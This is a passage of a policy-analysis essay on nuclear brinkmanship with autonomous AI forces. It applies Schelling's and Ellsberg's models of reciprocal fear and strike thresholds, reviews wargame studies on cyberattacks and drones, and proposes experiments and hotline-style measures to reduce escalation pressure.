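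The researchers should also vary two facts that Schwartz and Horowitz held constant or left out. Some respondents would read that intelligence agencies had confirmed Russia's claim, others that the agencies were uncertain about it, and the rest that the agencies thought Russia was probably bluffing. Separately, some would read that the machines would stop if NATO stayed out, and others that they might continue even then. Everyone would then estimate the chance of nuclear war from any cause if NATO intervened and if it did not. The difference between the two estimates would show how much danger respondents thought a concession would remove.

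Two additions to the experiment could help explain why the MPs became more cautious. Asking respondents for a range as well as a best guess would show whether they were less sure about machines. Telling half of them that their advice would stay secret would test whether they wanted an excuse, since people need an excuse less when they don't have to defend a decision in public.

The main difficulty is finding enough legislators. If each MP read only one version, detecting a nine-point difference between two versions with reasonable reliability would take about 480 MPs for each, or 960 in total, which is more than the House of Commons has. Researchers could recruit from several parliaments, or include officials and military officers. The wargames in Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, are a useful model because they included officers, officials and academics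 from around the world. A wargame would also let players delay, negotiate or try to disable the machines, as well as support or oppose an attack.

A laboratory game with real money could test whether it matters that an AI has an aim. Suppose a player has £20, can pay £2 to concede, and loses everything in a disaster. The player's critical risk is 10%. If standing firm carries a 15% risk and conceding ends the danger, a player who wants the most money on average should concede. If conceding would still leave a 10% risk, the same player should stand firm.

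For some players, a random draw would decide whether disaster occurred. Others would face an AI program pursuing a goal. They would learn that it had caused disaster in 15 of its last 100 games against opponents who refused to concede, and how often it had done so after a concession. If players conceded equally often in both groups, an AI with a known record would be as effective a threat as a random draw. If they conceded less often to the program, their explanations might show whether they had expected to outwit it or had doubted that it would stop if they conceded.

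## Whether a rival would strike first or hold back

The British respondents could only support or oppose joining the attack on Russia's forces. A government facing AI forces that nobody can recall can also choose to destroy them before they escalate. Schelling's strategy works if fear makes the rival give way, but the same fear could make the rival attack instead.

### Reciprocal fear

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this mutual fear could lead two people to shoot even if they reasoned carefully about it.

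Schelling found that a small risk of attack does not grow through each side's worry about the other's worries, if both know the basic risks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance is 80% and the other's is still 20%, the more reliable side gets 0.1 on average by attacking and −0.14 by holding back. It therefore attacks, and the unreliable side, expecting this, attacks too. Both sides attack whenever either one's chance is above 50%. If both chances are lower than that, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the danger.

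The spiral does appear if people shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation, because each man's nervousness makes the other more nervous. Schelling showed that a warning system can cause the same spiral between calm governments. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely can set its system to react to weaker evidence. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch one by mistake. Its rival sees that it is in greater danger and does the same.

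AI forces would behave much like such a warning system, since their software has to determine how much evidence of an attack is enough to act on. Suppose each side's forces start with a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, and each side's adjustments raise that to 20% plus half the chance it sees on the other side. The chance rises to 30%, then to 35%, and settles at 40%. If each side added only a quarter, the chance would settle just below 27%. How strongly each side reacts can therefore matter as much as how dangerous its forces were at the start.

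### When a strike pays

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how likely an enemy attack must seem before a government would rather strike first. Let N be the value to it of no war, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. It does better by striking when the chance of being struck is above

(N − F) / (N − S).

Ellsberg called this a "critical risk" too, but "strike threshold" is clearer here because the threshold is for attacking, not for giving way.

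The same formula works for a strike on AI forces. Suppose the threatened rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and p is the chance that the AI forces will escalate and cause one. If the rival waits, its expected loss is p × 1,000. If it strikes, it loses 100 for certain and still faces a 20% chance of the disaster, for an expected loss of 300. Striking is better once p exceeds 30%. But if the strike destroys the forces' command links and the surviving units carry on alone, it might leave a 40% chance of disaster. The expected loss from striking would then be 500, and the threshold would be 50%.

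The machines account for only part of p, because their owner might also order an attack out of fear that the target is about to strike. If the machines have a 20% chance of escalating, and the target thinks there is a separate 15% chance that the owner will attack out of fear, the combined chance is 32%. The target should then strike, although neither danger alone would justify it. If the owner can see how close the target is to striking, it has more reason to attack first, which raises p again.

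These figures leave out the option of conceding, which is the response brinkmanship is meant to produce. In the standard example, disaster is an equally large loss and conceding is a loss of only 10, so the target should concede once the risk passes 1%, long before it reaches 30%. A careful owner would never create a risk of 30%, because it can tolerate only about 2% itself. On these assumptions, brinkmanship with AI forces should not provoke a first strike.

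The result changes if conceding would not end the danger. If a 30% risk remained after a concession, the target's expected loss from conceding would be about 307, slightly more than from striking. The result also changes if the target expects to lose little by striking. A cyberattack with a direct loss of 20 and a 1% chance of disaster has an expected loss of 30, so its strike threshold is only 3%. The target would then prefer it to conceding if a concession left a risk of more than about 2%. A first strike is therefore most likely when the target doubts that conceding would stop the machines and believes that it can disable them easily.

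### What makes a strike more or less tempting

The table applies the same invented losses to strikes with different effects.

| Effect of the strike | Chance of disaster afterwards | Total cost | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forces stop because they lose their orders | 5% | 150 | 15% |
| Most of the forces are disabled | 20% | 300 | 30% |
| Surviving units act alone | 40% | 500 | 50% |
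| The owner probably retaliates with nuclear weapons | 60% | 700 | 70% |

A rival can disable only the forces it can find. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation. But they would have done a lot of damage if the United States struck first, which would have given Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack and to strike before it came. Missile submarines have the opposite effect because they are hard to destroy. AI-directed ships waiting off a rival's coast would be more like the missiles in Europe.

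Small drones spread over a wide area are harder to find, but the target might attack whatever directs them. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complex networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions make accidental or inadvertent escalation more likely. An owner that spreads out its command system to protect it could therefore make its forces harder to control.

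Whether a strike would stop the forces or set them off depends partly on how the owner has programmed them. Leys imagines American machines near the Korean border that would attack North Korea if enough of its troops crossed. To convince South Korea that Washington would not call them off, the United States would have to program them to cut all communication once an attack was triggered. North Korea could not then stop the attack by destroying American command posts. But Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set the machines off.

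A fail-safe rule has the opposite drawback. The target could end the danger without conceding, by jamming the radio links until the forces' orders expired. This would be most tempting to a target that stands to lose a lot by conceding. If it would lose 200 by conceding, for example, it would rather lose 150 by launching a strike that stops the forces. Governments that want their machines to be safe may therefore need to protect the links that keep the machines running.

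A target with several hours of warning can move its forces out of danger or ask the owner what is happening. With only seconds, it has to decide in advance what its own machines will do. Drone swarms would leave almost no warning time. Altmann and Sauer argue that they would also tempt a government to attack first because they put no crews at risk, can be cheap, and can overwhelm a defence by coming from many directions at once.

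The machines might strike first without their government wanting it. Leys's fictional war in the South China Sea begins when an autonomous American aircraft classifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and attacks it. Both systems are destroyed, along with the records that might have explained why. Both governments then have to deal with the result, though neither has weighed the consequences in the table.

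A secure second-strike capability on either side makes a first strike less attractive. The target has to fear nuclear retaliation if the owner has one, and can wait if it has one itself, since the AI forces cannot disarm it. Swarms able to attack nuclear forces would make second-strike capabilities less secure, and Altmann and Sauer think the mere possibility of such an attack would make nuclear powers more nervous, even if an attacker had little confidence in success. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that conventional weapons able to limit nuclear retaliation may create incentives for pre-emption.

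### Players who could disable a rival's weapons

The wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* tested what people do when they think they can stop a rival from using its nuclear weapons. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and taken over the region. In a later, more severe crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

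The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbour could use the same kind of attack on them. This produced four groups, since a team could have the cyberattack, the vulnerability, both or neither.

| | Cyberattack only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
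|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the cyberattack they had in the severe crisis | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Having vulnerable nuclear weapons did not make teams strike before they lost the ability to. Among players whose teams had the vulnerability but no cyberattack of their own, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the severe one said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their weapons would work. Teams that could disable the neighbour's weapons were more dangerous. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included the cyberattack in their plans. Some teams without a cyberattack assumed they had one and built their plans around it.

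If the groups were about equal in size, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But all of those teams had the cyberattack, and the chance of that would be less than 1 in 500 if having it made no difference.

The players' confidence is a bad sign for AI brinkmanship. The researchers described the cyberattack and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, including the uncertainties, yet players tended to trust the attack and play down the vulnerability. A government that overrated its ability to disable AI forces would make a similar mistake. If it thought a strike would leave a 5% chance of disaster when the true figure was 40%, it would strike once the risk reached 15% instead of 50%.

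Some of the vulnerable teams tried to deter the neighbour from attacking by giving junior commanders authority to launch, or by automating the launch, and telling the neighbour they had done so. One team proposed announcing that every nuclear site could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These measures also made an accidental launch more likely. The game did not test whether the announcements would have worked, because no team played the neighbour.

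Because there was no opponent, no team suffered retaliation for its choices, either. The researchers deliberately made the cyberattack more powerful than a real one would probably be, and they aimed it at weapons that people controlled. Cutting a human commander off from nuclear weapons usually stops a launch, but AI forces that are cut off might keep fighting on their own. Players might have been more careful if they had been told about that difference.

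### Attacks on machines with nobody aboard

A rival may also expect a mild response if it destroys only machines. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew aboard a lost aircraft changed the response. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan the American response to the loss of a reconnaissance aircraft in a fictional crisis. The aircraft was a drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, who were told that all four people aboard had died. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, and one participant summed up his team's view as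 "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three of the other teams recommended a strike.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. In a survey, 158 American officers similarly favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

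Leys expects the same pattern between the United States and China. In one of his scenarios, an autonomous American aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a crewed fighter, and both governments respond by sending more unmanned patrols. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous", because leaders will take risks with machines that they would not take with pilots.

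Restraint after a loss can encourage the next attack. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that leaders who expect little retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down. In the strike example, if the target expected to lose only 20 instead of 100 for certain, its threshold would fall from 30% to 22%. The drone teams worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks, so they proposed measures such as fighter escorts, diplomatic protests and threats to retaliate next time.

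Lin-Greenberg's drones also had remote pilots, and people decided how to respond to their loss. AI forces with authority to defend themselves might respond before any officer could decide that losing a machine did not justify a war. A target that expected restraint because of earlier incidents could then face a much more violent response. Even if people kept control of the response, attacks on machines could lead to deaths later, as they did in RAND's wargame.

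### Sabotage before the danger exists

A government might sabotage a rival's AI projects before any crisis began. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named by analogy with mutual assured destruction. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises the idea, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone would face preventive sabotage by its rivals.

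A pre-emptive attacker thinks the other side is about to attack, while a preventive attacker thinks the danger is still some way off but will be harder to stop later. Suppose sabotage brings a loss of 10 units and a 2% chance of a war that would bring a loss of 1,000, for an expected loss of 30. Sabotage is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a later disaster as bad as that war by more than three percentage points.

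This logic depends heavily on how long sabotage delays a project. If each round sets the project back by only a year and the owner keeps rebuilding, ten rounds would carry about an 18% chance of war. That would be worse than allowing a project with a 10% chance of causing disaster. The owner might also hide the project or spread it across several sites, which would make the next round harder and leave rivals less sure of the project's progress.

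Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if countries believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. That reason is stronger when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain such complete power. If they are right, countries could risk a war over an advantage that never comes, because they would attack on the basis of that belief.

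Sabotage is hard to use as a threat because a state that reveals how it would break into a rival's systems gives the rival a chance to fix the flaw. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, earlier research on cyber operations concluded that a state with such an advantage may feel pressure to use it before it disappears. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that cyber operations against nuclear command give states incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A rival could therefore keep quiet about its ability to disable a state's AI forces, and that state would go on making threats it thought were safe.

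A government that plans to use AI forces for brinkmanship faces a dilemma over when to reveal them. Announcing them early gives rivals time to sabotage them. If the government keeps them secret until a crisis, they are safer from sabotage but may frighten a rival that has had no time to plan a calm response.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

Some measures make a rival less afraid of a deliberate attack without making the machines safer. Altmann and Sauer count the hotline between Moscow and Washington, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, among the safeguards against unwanted escalation. In the earlier example, the machines had a 20% chance of escalating, and the rival saw a 15% chance that the owner would attack out of fear. If calls between leaders cut the rival's estimate of that attack to 5%, the combined chance would fall from 32% to 24%, below the strike threshold of 30%.

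A hotline would help most if leaders could also check what they heard. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence system shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia blames a possible malfunction. Nobody can verify this, but the United States could still use it as a reason to call for inspections instead of military action. Altmann and Sauer suggest that weapons carry "glass boxes" to keep secure records of the data passing between the weapon and its operators. An international organisation could examine the records after an incident. Leys doubts that its findings would be much use if the incident had already led to fighting.

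Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents would try to prevent the incidents themselves. It is modeled on the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, which required ships to stay clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. Naval officers from both countries also met regularly to discuss problems. A version for AI forces could set minimum distances, require vessels to signal when they were operating autonomously, and commit each side to call the other promptly after a collision. Machines might follow such rules more consistently than captains did. But the rules would do little to stop a system that broke them to serve its own aim, or an owner that sent its ships close to a rival to frighten it.

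An owner engaged in brinkmanship wants the target to fear the machines but not to expect a deliberate attack, so it would probably accept a hotline. It would probably reject minimum distances, which would take away much of its leverage.

Schelling thought that rivals should help each other to feel secure. He compared them to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, a rich state might gain by paying for improvements to its rival's warning system. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that cooperation against surprise attack is compatible with a national military policy. But he saw that rivals would have trouble enforcing a deal to make their warning systems less sensitive, because neither could see how long the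 other would wait to be sure of an attack. Rivals would find the settings of each other's AI forces just as hard to observe.

Without waiting for an agreement, states can also make their networks harder to disable. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* recommends fewer central hubs and more alternative connections, so that attackers are less confident of success. For AI forces, extra connections would also make a recall order more likely to get through. They could raise the rival's strike threshold and lower the residual risk, but they would make it harder for the owner to claim that it had lost control.

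### A wargame that could settle it

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for many more experimental wargames on how AI affects people's decisions in nuclear crises. In one such game, teams could play a government facing AI forces that their owner says it cannot recall. Each team could concede, wait or attack the forces. The researchers would randomly vary whether the forces would stop if the team conceded, and whether they would stop or carry on alone if an attack cut their communication links.

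If teams attacked mainly when a concession would not end the danger, the owner could avoid most first strikes by making its forces easier to stop. If they attacked whenever they thought they could disable the machines, even when a concession would have made them safe, deploying such forces would be much more dangerous than Schelling's theory suggests. The researchers should ask each team to estimate the chance of disaster before it decides, to tell whether the team attacked out of fear or because an attack looked easy.

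To detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of teams that attack, such an experiment would need about 80 teams of five in each of two groups. That is about 800 people, compared with the 580 in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Some of the games should also have a second team playing the owner, since reciprocal fear can build up only if both sides can attack.
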